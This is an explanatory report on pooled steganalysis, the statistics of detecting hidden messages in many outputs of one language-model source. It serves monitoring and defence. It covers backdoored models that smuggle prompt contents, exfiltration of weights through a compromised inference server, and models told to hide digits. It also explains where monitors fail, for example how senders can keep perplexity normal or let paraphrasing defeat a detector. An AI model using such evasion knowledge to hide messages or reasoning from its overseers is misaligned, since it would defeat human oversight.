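# Pooled steganalysis of language-model outputs: detecting hidden messages by combining evidence from many outputs of one source

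## What is pooled steganalysis, and why test many outputs together?

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a photograph, a sound file or a paragraph of text. Steganalysis is the attempt to detect such messages. In pooled steganalysis, the tester measures many objects from one source and combines the measurements to judge whether that source is hiding messages. The method was developed largely for digital images. It now matters for large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, because they write by repeatedly choosing among plausible words, and those choices can carry information that no reader notices.

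In the rest of this report, the *source* is the one model, agent or server whose outputs are tested together. The *monitor* is whoever tests them; older papers call this party the warden. The *payload* is the hidden message, measured in bits, and the *payload rate* is the number of hidden bits per token or per output.

### The prisoners and the warden

The standard illustration is Simmons's prisoners' problem, which Cachin retells in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (2000). Alice and Bob are in jail and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will move them to a high-security prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Encryption alone wouldn't help them, because the warden would see from the ciphertext that they were hiding something. They need a way to hide the plan so that Bob can recover it from a letter that looks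 to the warden like an ordinary one about the weather.

The warden can act on suspicion alone, without reading the plan. Steganalysis likewise aims only to decide whether a payload exists. The usual assumption is that the warden knows the hiding method in full and lacks only a secret key that Alice and Bob share, so he may be quite sure that a message exists without knowing what it says.

What counts as suspicious depends on what the prisoners would normally write. Cachin illustrates this with the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with an equally long random key, so that the result looks like random bits. Such a message would be undetectable on a line that normally carries random bits, but a warden would not let prisoners send each other random bits. Every test therefore needs a *benign baseline*, the distribution of whatever the monitor measures when the source hides nothing.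 If the baseline is wrong, the verdict will be unreliable even if the rest of the statistics are sound.

Cachin treats the warden's decision as a hypothesis test, a choice between two explanations of the same observation. The test has two error rates: the *false-alarm rate*, which is the probability of flagging a source that hides nothing, and the *miss rate*, which is the probability of not flagging a source that hides something. A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but raises the miss rate. Cachin remarks that false alarms usually receive less attention, and that an outside rule might forbid them altogether to protect innocent users. False alarms are the more pressing concern for anyone who monitors a large volume of mostly harmless text.

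### How a language model picks a word, and how the choice can carry a bit

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, the token's logit *z*, and turns these numbers into probabilities. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, give the usual formula:

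p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here *T* is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. Suppose that only "cold" and "chilly" can follow "The morning was", with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1. The same logits give probabilities of about 0.67 and 0.33 at temperature 2, and about 0.94 and 0.06 at temperature 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of "cold" approaches 1.

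The program then picks one token, a step called sampling. *N-gram Language Models*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin, describes this as choosing a random point on a line from 0 to 1. Each word covers a stretch of the line as long as its probability, and the program prints the word whose stretch contains the point. In the example, any point below 0.8 gives "cold". The program adds the word to the text and repeats the procedure for the next one. Some widely used software instead uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a separate random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the largest sum. A token's chance of being picked is the same under both methods.

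A generator computes the random numbers from a starting number, the *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. The same model with the same prompt, settings and seed should therefore, in principle, write the same text twice, but small rounding differences in hardware and software often make the two runs diverge, as Rinberg and colleagues stress.

Suppose a sender and a receiver agree that "cold" means 0 and "chilly" means 1. Instead of using the random number to choose between them, the sender writes whichever word stands for the next bit of the payload, and an onlooker just sees a sentence about a morning.

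How visible is this? Senders normally encrypt a payload first, and encrypted bits behave like fair coin flips. Had the model given both words probability 0.5, the substitution would leave their frequencies exactly as they were, and nobody who saw only the text could detect it. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the source now writes "chilly" half the time when it should write it one time in five. A single "chilly" proves nothing. Over a thousand such choices, though, an honest source would write it about 200 times and this one about 500 times, and chance does not produce a gap of that size. (This is arithmetic on an invented example; real senders are more careful about which choices they use.)

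### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

To test real text, a monitor needs a measure of how unexpected the words were. The basic one is *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. "Cold", at probability 0.8, has a surprisal of 0.32 bits, and "chilly", at 0.2, has 2.32 bits. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero.

*Entropy* is the average surprisal before the choice, with each token weighted by its probability:

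H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i

For the two words, the entropy of the choice is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 0.72 bits. An even choice between two words has an entropy of exactly one bit. Entropy also limits how much a sender can hide while keeping the word frequencies natural. Here the limit is 0.72 bits per choice on average, and the crude cold-or-chilly code hides a full bit only by distorting the frequencies.

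*Perplexity* is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token, and it expresses that average as roughly a number of equally likely options. Equivalently, for a text of *N* tokens to which the model assigns probability *P*, perplexity is P^(−1/N). The textbook's example is a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, and the test text "red red red red blue". A model that gives each word probability 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on this text, which corresponds to three equally likely options at every step. A second model gives red probability 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is 1.89. Perplexity therefore depends on both the text and the model that scores it.

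In the same example, a sender might change one "red" to "blue" to hide a bit, which would raise the second model's perplexity from 1.89 to 2.87. That is a large increase for five words, but in a five-hundred-word answer the effect of one such change would be indistinguishable from the text's ordinary variation.

The simplest detector built on this idea is a perplexity filter. The monitor computes each message's perplexity from the probabilities of a trusted *reference model* and flags messages whose perplexity is unusually high. Rinberg and colleagues consider this only a low-effort first defence, because a capable sender can limit the changes to tokens that keep the whole message's perplexity low.

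### Three kinds of sender

"A language model hides a message" can describe three quite different situations, and the monitor's chances differ a good deal between them.

Sometimes a person uses a model to hide a message. She runs the model on her own machine, uses the payload to steer the sampling, and posts the result. The receiver runs the same model and uses a shared key to recover the payload from the text. Rinberg and colleagues note that such schemes can hide almost as many bits as the text has entropy, as long as nobody alters the text before it reaches the receiver. The model itself is not compromised, so the source under test is the person's account. The monitor will often have the posted text but not the prompt, the seed, or perhaps even the name of the model.

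In a different case, an attacker controls the inference server, the machine that holds a model and runs its sampler. The attacker can then change which tokens go out to customers without changing the model. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) lists what could be smuggled out this way, including private prompts, arbitrary data, and the model's own weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. The owner can't close this channel because the server must return text to be useful. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, without any check, a one-terabyte model could be smuggled out in ordinary traffic in about a day. But the owner knows the prompt and the seed and has a clean copy of the model, so a trusted machine can rerun the request to find which tokens should have come out. This check detects even the even-odds substitution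 that doesn't change word frequencies.

The remaining sender is a model that hides content through its trained behaviour. The payload is already in the model's probabilities, so nobody needs to tamper with the sampler. *TrojanStego* (2025) describes an attacker who fine-tunes a model (trains it further on chosen examples) to smuggle confidential text from its prompt into natural-looking answers, then offers the model for public download. In the experiments, the model conveyed a 32-bit secret with 87% accuracy, and with over 97% when the receiver took a majority vote across several outputs. Each extra output helps the receiver but also gives the monitor more to test. Rerunning the model would not help the monitor, because an honest rerun reproduces the hidden content. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme does not cover a model that leaks as part of its intended behaviour.

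A benign baseline is also hardest to get for this sender. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) say that the search for a baseline for the reasoning models write before answering is circular, because collecting harmless examples requires already knowing which examples are harmless. They add that borrowing a baseline from another model is risky, since normal reasoning text varies a lot between models.

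Anwar and colleagues see "early signs" that current models can hide messages by themselves. In *NEST*, Karpov (2026) asked 34 models to hide digits in the first letters of their sentences, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.5, got every sequence of eight single digits right. Karpov gave five models a harder test, in which they had to solve a problem in the hidden text while openly answering another question. They did no better than when they wrote a row of meaningless full stops before answering. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave three smaller models messages to hide in 7,200 responses. In 706 of these, the researchers could rebuild the message from word lengths or initial letters, patterns that the instructions had not specified. In both studies the researchers told the models to hide something, so neither is evidence that a model does it unasked. Karpov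 also concedes that prompting cannot reveal abilities that only further training would bring out.

### Why one output is too little

Andrew Ker, a computer scientist at Oxford, named the pooled problem in 2006. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, he imagines a criminal with a large collection of innocent pictures on his computer. The criminal hides a small piece of his secret in each of many pictures, believing this is safer than filling a few. The police then seize the computer. Even the best available detector makes mistakes, so testing every picture would produce many positives whether or not he had hidden anything.

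Ker claims that a false-alarm rate as low as 1 in 100,000 is "simply not possible" with the evidence from one object, unless the hiding method is so poor that it leaves a signature or the object is enormous, such as a whole film. He was writing about images, but made-up figures can illustrate the same difficulty for any kind of score. Suppose that the scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve, and that a payload raises the average by half a standard deviation. A threshold that 1% of harmless outputs exceed catches about 3.4% of the outputs with a payload. A threshold that only 1 in 100,000 harmless outputs exceeds catches roughly 1 in 12,000 of the outputs with a payload.

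If a monitor tests outputs one by one and flags the source on any positive, testing more outputs makes a false accusation more likely. At a 1% false-alarm rate, 1,000 harmless outputs give about ten alarms. If the outputs are independent, the chance of no alarms at all is about 1 in 23,000, so almost every honest source would be flagged. The monitor can tighten the threshold until the whole batch has a 1% chance of a false alarm, but this requires a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for each output, which Ker thought out of reach. In the made-up example, a source that hid a payload in all 1,000 outputs would then have about an 8% chance of being caught.

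The lenient threshold is more useful if the monitor counts the alarms instead of asking which outputs raised them. In a thousand outputs, the hiding source sets off about 34 alarms and an honest one about ten, a difference far too large to be luck. Even this crude way of pooling evidence gives the monitor a strong case, and Ker compares it with better ones.

Ker defines the task over a whole set of objects. The sender has *N* objects, hides something in a fraction *r* of them, and fills a proportion *p* of the capacity of each one used. The monitor has to decide whether *r* = 0 or *r* > 0. Finding out which objects carry the payload, and how much of it, is a separate problem that the monitor may leave unsolved. The sender has a fixed amount to hide, so *rp* is fixed, but he can choose how to split it between *r* and *p*. With 1,000 pictures and a payload worth 1% of their total capacity,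 he can fill 1% of every picture (dense hiding) or all of ten pictures (sparse hiding), and a pooled test has to account for both.

The same difficulty arises with language models. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that a patient attacker on a compromised server may leave too little evidence in any one token, while an alarm on single tokens will eventually go off on harmless traffic. They tested such an alarm on four open models, using a rule from Rinberg and colleagues to class tokens as dangerous and stopping at the first one. The alarm went off in at least 98% of simulated streams of 250 harmless responses, but never on streams from an attacker who could not see the sampling seed. The missed attacks were partly due to the particular rule, which looked for tokens far down the model's ranking, while this attacker used only tokens near the top. Rinberg and colleagues had also left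 open how to combine evidence over time. The false alarms are a more general problem, because any rule that stops at the first dangerous token gives harmless traffic another chance to trigger it with every response.

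## How does weak evidence add up over many outputs?

Counting alarms wastes information. An output that barely crosses the threshold counts as much as one far beyond it, and an output just below the threshold is not counted at all. The monitor does better by scoring every output by how strongly it favours one explanation over the other and adding the scores.

Take a weaker payload than the one in the last example. The scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and hiding moves the mean to 0.1 without changing the spread. Drawn on the same axes, the two curves would be hard to tell apart. (The numbers that follow from this example are arithmetic on an invented case. Nobody measured them on a model.)

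### The log-likelihood ratio

Write P(x) for the probability that a source that hides nothing produces the observation x, and Q(x) for the probability that a hiding source produces it. The *log-likelihood ratio* of x is

ℓ(x) = ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

A positive log-likelihood ratio favours hiding and a negative one favours innocence. For the two bell curves, the formula reduces to ℓ(x) = 0.1x − 0.005. A score of 2 is weak evidence of hiding, even though only about one harmless output in 44 exceeds it, because such high scores are also rare from a hiding source. Its log-likelihood ratio is 0.195, so a hiding source is only about 22% more likely than an honest one to produce it.

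When outputs are independent, the probability of a whole batch is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the ratios add:

L = ℓ(x₁) + ℓ(x₂) + … + ℓ(xₙ)

In the example, the sum of the log-likelihood ratios is 0.1 times the sum of the scores, minus 0.005n, so the monitor only has to keep a running total. Log-likelihood ratios also add across the tokens of a single output, because the probability of a text is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2020, *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*). That product is exact even though the tokens depend on each other. Across outputs, the simple sum requires independence, which real outputs of one source often lack.

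### KL divergence

How fast the total grows depends on the average log-likelihood ratio. For a hiding source, that average is

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) ln( Q(x) / P(x) )

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of Q from P. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. It is never negative, and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. For an honest source, the total moves in the opposite direction, by D(P‖Q) per output on average.

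D(Q‖P) and D(P‖Q) can differ. In the cold-or-chilly code, which turns a 0.8–0.2 choice into an even one, D(Q‖P) is 0.223 nats per choice and D(P‖Q) is 0.193. Steganography papers usually put the hiding source first, as *Shifting-Merging* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does, but one of the main results below requires the honest source first. For two bell curves of equal spread, the divergence is half the squared shift in either order, so a shift of 0.1 gives D = 0.1²/2 = 0.005 nats.

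A single log-likelihood ratio in the example has a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times its average, so the evidence from one output is nearly all noise. Over n outputs from a source that hides messages, the expected total grows as 0.005n, while its standard deviation grows only as 0.1√n. After 100 outputs, the expected total is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. After 10,000, it is 50, with a standard deviation of 10.

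### The best possible test

When P and Q are both known, no other way of using the scores is better than adding up these ratios. By the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, no test with the same false-alarm rate has a lower miss rate than one that flags a batch when its log-likelihood ratio exceeds a threshold.

The monitor must choose which batches to flag. Flagging a particular batch raises the false-alarm rate by that batch's probability under P and the detection rate by its probability under Q. To detect as much as possible within a fixed limit on false alarms, the monitor should flag the batches with the highest ratio of Q to P until it reaches that limit.

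Real monitors seldom know Q, since they don't know how the sender hides messages. This matters less in the bell-curve example, because the best test flags a high total score whatever the size of the upward shift. In general, the monitor has to guess Q or use a test that allows for several possibilities. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text with Performance Guarantees* (2026) does something similar for the related problem of recognising machine-written text, where the alternative hypothesis is a mixture of many language models.

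The monitor divides the sum of the scores by √n, where n is the number of outputs. For an honest source, the result follows the standard bell curve whatever n is. For a hiding source, the curve's mean moves to 0.1√n. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 puts the threshold at 3.09. With one output, the monitor flags the hiding source about 0.14% of the time, against 0.10% for an honest one. The chance of detection reaches 50% when 0.1√n equals 3.09, which takes about 955 outputs.

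| Outputs pooled | Chance of detection, false-alarm rate 1 in 1,000 | Chance of detection, false-alarm rate 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 0.0016% |
| 100 | 1.8% | 0.05% |
| 400 | 14% | 1.2% |
| 955 | 50% | 12% |
| 1,910 | 90% | 54% |
| 3,080 | 99.3% | 90% |

For bell curves of equal spread there is a general formula:

n = (a + b)² / (2D)

Here a is the threshold that the false-alarm rate requires, and b is the extra margin needed for the desired chance of detection. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a = 4.26, and 90% detection gives b = 1.28, so the monitor needs about 3,080 outputs.

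At 90% detection, cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold raises the number of outputs needed only from about 1,910 to 3,080. The rate of 1 in 100,000 that Ker called "simply not possible" is therefore within reach for a batch, if the monitor has the outputs and the baseline is right. Fainter payloads increase the number much more. Halving the shift to 0.05 quarters D and quadruples the outputs needed for a 50% chance of detection, from 955 to about 3,820. The half-standard-deviation shift in the earlier example needs only about 38 for the same chance.

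A monitor could instead count alarms, meaning outputs that score above a set threshold. If 1% of harmless outputs exceeded that threshold, the monitor would need about eleven times as many outputs here to get the same separation as it would by adding scores.

### Stein's lemma: how quickly misses become rare

Bell curves are convenient, but KL divergence governs the error rates of other distributions too. *Stein's lemma* covers a monitor that fixes the false-alarm rate and keeps collecting independent outputs. The miss rate of the best test then falls roughly as

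miss rate ≈ exp(−nD), with D = D(P‖Q)

For an honest source, the total L settles near −nD as the number of outputs n grows. A monitor can flag any batch whose total is above −n(D − ε), where ε is a small margin. When n is large, it will almost never flag an honest source. A hiding source escapes only if its batch's total is at or below that threshold. By the definition of L, a hiding source is at most exp(−n(D − ε)) times as likely as an honest one to produce any such batch. The honest source's probabilities for all these batches sum to at most 1, so the miss rate is at most exp(−n(D − ε)).

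No other test achieves a better exponent. To keep false alarms rare, a monitor must let through most of the batches that honest sources typically produce, and a hiding source produces such a batch with probability about exp(−nD).

Varshney and colleagues apply the lemma to telling genuine text from generated text, where D is the model's cross-entropy on genuine text (the average surprisal it assigns to that text) minus the text's own entropy. A model with lower perplexity is therefore harder to detect, and the lemma gives the exact relation. If D were 0.005 nats per token, the model's perplexity on genuine text would be 0.5% above the lowest possible value. When tokens depend on one another, the exponent becomes the long-run average of the log-likelihood ratio per token, if that average converges.

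The approximation exp(−nD) can be far below the actual miss rate, because the lemma is exact only about the exponent as n grows without limit. In the example, with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a miss rate of 0.8% at 955 outputs, but the actual rate is 50%. At 10,000 outputs, the formula gives about 2 × 10⁻²² and the actual rate is about 2 × 10⁻¹². A monitor that used the formula to decide how many outputs to collect would stop far too early.

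### Pinsker's inequality: what no test can achieve

A sender wants the opposite kind of guarantee, a limit on how well any monitor can do. The starting point is the *total variation distance* between P and Q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. "The monitor flags the batch" is one such event. Its probability under Q can exceed its probability under P by at most the total variation distance, TV, so

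false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − TV

This result is Le Cam's lemma. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof and shows that a likelihood-ratio test reaches the limit exactly.

For a batch of outputs, TV is hard to calculate directly. *Pinsker's inequality* bounds it by a quantity that is easy to calculate: TV is at most √(KL/2). Since log-likelihood ratios add over independent outputs, so do their averages, and the KL divergence of the whole batch is nD. Hence, whatever the test,

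false-alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − √(nD/2)

With 100 outputs in the example, nD is 0.5 and the square root is also 0.5, so the two error rates must sum to at least 0.5. A monitor that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate will miss at least 49% of hiding sources. *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses the same steps to derive a limit on how well any method can learn to predict from n labelled examples.

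Pinsker's floor is lower than the smallest sum of errors a test can achieve, which is about 0.62 at 100 outputs. At 400 outputs the floor drops to zero, although the best test's errors still sum to 0.32, and beyond that point the inequality guarantees the sender nothing. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which covers how to tell which of two models wrote a text, uses a bound that stays above zero for any number of outputs. The errors sum to at least ½ exp(−nD), which is 0.07 at 400 outputs. This bound is weaker than Pinsker's for small batches, giving 0.30 at 100.

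The limit holds "whatever the test" only among tests that use the same data, because D depends on what the monitor looks at. The 0.005 nats in the example is the divergence between two distributions of scores, so it limits every test that uses those scores. Turning a text into a score can only lose information, so a monitor that reads the full text or chooses a better score may have a larger D.

### When prompts differ, and when D is zero

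A model has many choices when asked for a poem but almost none when asked for the capital of France, and some senders deliberately adapt to this difference. *OD-Stega* (2024), by Huang, Just and colleagues, lets the sender distort the model's probabilities more where their entropy is higher, so the permitted KL divergence changes from one token to the next.

When the divergence D varies from output to output, the evidence from independent outputs still adds, so the monitor replaces nD with D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ, which is n times the average D over the prompts actually sent. A monitor that measures D on poems will therefore misjudge how much evidence it gets from traffic that is mostly factual questions.

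The best test does change, because it has to give more weight to the prompts where hiding would show. Suppose that one prompt in ten invites an open answer, in which hiding shifts the score by 0.316 standard deviations, and that hiding has no effect on the score in the other nine. The average D is again 0.005. A monitor that can identify the open prompts and ignore the rest again has a 50% chance of detection with about 955 outputs, counting the ignored ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If it averages all the scores equally, the outputs from the other prompts add only noise, so its chance falls to about 1.7%, and it would need roughly 9,550 outputs to get back to 50%.

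If D is zero for every prompt, no number of outputs helps the monitor. P and Q are then the same distribution, so every log-likelihood ratio is ln 1 = 0 and so is their sum. The two error rates sum to at least 1, which is no better than flagging sources at random. Bai and colleagues define perfect security as D = 0, and some schemes achieve it in principle. But if D is even one millionth of a nat per output, the formula above gives a 50% chance of detection after about 4.8 million outputs. Someone reading one person's posts could not collect that many, but the owner of a busy server perhaps could.

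Whether D is zero also depends on what information the monitor has. The even-odds word substitution has D = 0 for anyone who sees only the text, but not for an owner who can rerun the request with the same seed.

### The same argument about AI-written text

In 2023, researchers trying to detect machine-written text publicly disagreed about this arithmetic. They wanted to determine whether a person or a model wrote a text, not whether it contained a hidden message, but the same mathematics applies because both problems involve comparing two distributions of text.

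Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, argued that detection gets harder as models improve. They measured a detector by its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random machine text above a random human one, so that 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They proved that

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

where TV is the distance between human and machine text. If TV is below 0.2, even the best detector has an AUROC below 0.7. They also estimated TV for four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that it shrank as the model grew. To make this estimate feasible, they had sorted the vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of groups, so the trend is more informative than the values.

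Chakraborty and colleagues accepted the bound but objected to applying it to the distance for a single text. A monitor who suspects that a social-media account is a bot has many posts to examine, so the relevant distance is between whole collections of posts. That distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as posts accumulate, provided that the posts are independent and the single-post distance, δ, is greater than zero.

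Their proof uses a cruder test than the likelihood ratio. Because TV is δ, some set of texts has probability p + δ under the machine and p under humans. The monitor counts how many of the n texts fall in that set and compares the count with a threshold halfway between the two expected counts, (p + δ/2)n. Each error rate is then at most exp(−nδ²/2), so the number of texts needed grows at most in proportion to 1/δ². For δ = 0.1, about 600 texts are enough to bring the sum of the two error rates down to 0.1.

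The proof shows only that this many texts suffice, although the theorem is worded as though they were required. Some differences can be detected with far fewer. If one in ten machine texts had a feature that no human text has, 22 texts would bring the sum of the errors below 0.1. The 1/δ² rule suits small shifts spread over ordinary-looking texts, which a careful sender would aim for.

The same paper's experiments agree with the theory on the direction of the effect. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, several detectors went from an AUROC near 50% to about 90% as the texts got longer. A simple word-count classifier improved from 73% to 97% when it judged two texts from the same author type instead of one. This second gain seems too large to come from adding evidence alone. If the scores were independent and followed a bell curve, doubling the evidence would raise an AUROC of 73% to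 only about 81%, so either the scores were far from a bell curve or something else about the task had changed.

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the dispute over whether such text can be detected, discusses when extra samples are available. Bots post constantly and anyone can prompt a chatbot again, but a teacher with one essay from each student can't get more samples. Both sides of the dispute were right about the case they considered. A monitor that watches one deployed model can collect many outputs, as someone looking for bots can.

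More text can't fix a bad score. Sadasivan and colleagues had one model repeatedly paraphrase another's output, and the AUROC of the detectors that needed no training fell from 96.5% to 25.2%. An AUROC below 50% means that a detector more often than not ranks machine text as more human than human text. The more scores like these a monitor pooled, the more strongly the total would favor the wrong answer.

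*Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (Li, Chakraborty and Tewari, 2026) calculates how much editing defeats even an ideal test. In its model, an editor replaces each machine-written token with probability ε, and human writers are represented by a class of distributions. Each writer has a largest ratio, over all tokens and contexts, between the machine's probability for a token and the writer's. R is the smallest of these ratios across writers. If ε is at least 1 − 1/R, the editor can make the machine's text exactly follow the distribution of the writer with that smallest ratio, so the false-alarm and miss rates sum to at least 1, however long the text. If ε is lower, both rates approach zero as the text grows, and the miss rate does so exponentially. If R is 2, for example, the editor must be able to replace half the tokens to defeat the test.

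The proof treats text as a process with a fixed, finite memory. Nobody can run the ideal test directly, because it requires knowing both the human class and the editing rate, but it did suggest a practical fix. Li and colleagues limit how strongly any one token can count against machine authorship, because a few extreme values in a sum of token scores can cancel the evidence from all the rest. When 20% of the machine text was replaced by human text at random places, this limit raised the detection rate of Binoculars, an existing detector, by 27 percentage points at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

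In steganalysis, the counterpart to their class of human writers is the range of behaviour that a monitor would accept as harmless across different users, topics and model versions. A monitor rarely has one exact benign baseline. If a sender can match any one distribution in the range, D against that range is zero, even if his outputs differ plainly from those of the average harmless source.

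## What should be measured in each output?

The number of outputs a monitor needs depends on D, and D depends on the score as well as the sender. A badly chosen score can have a D of zero on text that a better one would expose within a few hundred words. A monitor that has the text, a reference model and perhaps the prompt can choose among five common kinds of score. (If it also has the sampling seed it can do much better, by rerunning the source model.)

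| Score | What the monitor needs | What changes the score |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal | The reference model's probability for each token | Words that are on average too unlikely, or too likely |
| Surprisal minus entropy | The reference model's full distribution at each position | The same, after allowing for how open the prompt is |
| Likelihood ratio | Each token's probability under two models | Text that fits one model better than the other |
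| Token rank | The reference model's ordering of the vocabulary | Choices too far down the ordering, or too near the top |
| Trained classifier | Labelled examples with and without payloads, then only the text | Whatever separated the training examples |

### Surprisal and its expected value

Average surprisal is the basis of the perplexity filter. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) calls it cross-entropy and uses it as a baseline for checking whether a provider ran the model it advertises.

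Much of the variation in the raw average comes from the prompts. Suppose that half of the prompts call for open-ended writing, with an average of 3 bits of surprisal per token, and half call for facts, with an average of 0.5 bits. Each output's average also varies randomly by about 0.1 bits, and a payload raises it by 0.05 bits. With these invented figures, a monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 needs about 6,000 outputs for a 50% chance of detection. Nearly all of those outputs are needed to average out the difference between the two kinds of prompt.

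The remedy is to subtract the surprisal that the reference model predicts. At each position *t*, the model q gives a whole distribution q_t over the next token, and the monitor computes

d_t = −log₂ q_t(x_t) − H(q_t)

where x_t is the token that actually appeared. If the source samples from q, this difference averages zero at every position, whatever the prompt. In the example only the 0.1 bits of chance variation remain, and about 38 outputs are enough.

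The monitor has to apply the same sampler settings as the source. An honest source running at temperature 0.7 picks likely words more often than it would at temperature 1, so a monitor that scores its text at temperature 1 will find a negative difference in nearly every output.

### The blind spot of perplexity

Suppose that a source draws words from a distribution p and the monitor scores them with q. The average surprisal is Σ p(x) log₂(1/q(x)). Since 1/q(x) equals 1/p(x) times p(x)/q(x), the logarithm splits into two parts:

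average surprisal = H(p) + D(p‖q)

The monitor is trying to measure D(p‖q), the divergence of the text from the reference, but it observes only the average surprisal, which is the sum of that divergence and the text's entropy. If hiding a message raises the divergence and lowers the entropy by the same amount, the average surprisal does not change.

In the simplest case, q gives each of two words a probability of 1/2. Each word then has a surprisal of one bit, so the average surprisal is one bit and the perplexity is 2, however often the source picks each word. A source that picks the first word 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits and a divergence of 0.53 bits, which still add up to one. A plain count of the first word does reveal the difference. Over 100 such positions, an honest source would write it about 50 times, with a standard deviation of 5, while this source would write it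 about 90 times, which is 8 standard deviations above the expected count.

Subtracting the entropy of q doesn't help, because one bit minus one bit is zero for both sources. The problem also arises when the options aren't all equally likely. If q gives three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a sender can drop the third word and write the second twice as often, and the average surprisal remains 1.5 bits. A sender whose code produces too many unlikely words can also lower the temperature at other positions until the average matches that of q. This usually increases the variance of the surprisals, so a monitor that records the variance as well as the mean may still detect it.

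Researchers who design hiding methods have often treated perplexity as the divergence. *Automatically Generate Steganographic Text Based on Markov Model and Huffman Coding* (2018) describes perplexity as the difference between the statistical distributions of generated and training text, and takes a smaller value to mean a closer match. By the formula above, a smaller value means a closer match only if the entropy stays fixed. In *Towards Near-imperceptible Steganographic Text*, Dai and Cai (2019) objected that the apparent safety of several systems rested on unstated assumptions about how fluent text behaves, and they measured total variation distance instead. *A Content-Preserving Secure Linguistic Steganography* (2025) still treats low perplexity as a sign of lower risk.

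In experiments, perplexity and statistical distance from normal text can move in opposite directions. *Zero-shot Generative Linguistic Steganography* (2024) discusses a pattern in which hiding more bits per word raises perplexity but lowers the measured distance. Such text reads worse to a person but is harder for a machine to detect. The paper measures distance with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, so the formula doesn't directly predict these results, but it does allow for them.

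Some recent work treats perplexity more carefully. *TI-StegoAlign* (2026) reports how far a text's perplexity is above or below that of a matching reference text, so suspiciously predictable text also counts as a deviation. This measure would still be zero for the 90-to-10 source. *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents* (2026) never uses perplexity to decide whether a message may pass, because an agent can leak information through its choice of meaning, the fields of a tool call or the timing of a message without making perplexity abnormal.

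### Comparing two models

A likelihood ratio removes the entropy term. The monitor scores each token with two models, q₁ and q₂, and adds up log₂(q₁/q₂). For text drawn from p, the average per token is

D(p‖q₂) − D(p‖q₁)

This is positive when the text is closer to q₁ than to q₂. In the two-word example, let q₂ be the even reference and q₁ a model of a sender who favours the first word 90 to 10. Each use of the first word adds 0.85 bits and each use of the second subtracts 2.32, so the sender's text averages 0.53 bits per choice, which equals the full divergence. But the monitor had to guess the sender's preference. If it had wrongly assumed that the sender favoured the second word 90 to 10, the same text would have averaged about −2 bits per choice and looked strongly innocent.

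Binoculars, the detector of machine-written text, also uses two models, though it doesn't compute a likelihood ratio in this sense. It divides the text's average surprisal under one model by the cross-entropy between the two models' predictions at the same positions. This corrects for open prompts much as subtracting the entropy does.

Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tested this score on hidden messages. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences from a novel so that each evoked one of eight colours, which hides three bits per sentence. To signal red, it changed "months of effort" to "months of bloodshed and effort". Shportko scored 300 such texts with two versions of Falcon-7B, an open model, then had a language model paraphrase the texts and scored them again. The average score fell from 1.65 to 1.34, far more than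 chance would explain (paired t-statistic of 5.11). But the score fell in only 63.3% of the pairs, where chance would give 50%.

That signal is weak in a single text but becomes clear over many. If honest texts scored like the paraphrases, and averages of the scores followed a bell curve, a monitor would need roughly 50 texts for an even chance of detection at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. However, honest texts probably don't score like the paraphrases. A reader could still recover the intended colour from 54.8% of the paraphrased sentences, against 12.5% by guessing, so the paraphrases still carried some of the payload. Paraphrasing by a language model may also lower the score for reasons unrelated to any message. The experiment did not include a comparison with the original sentences.

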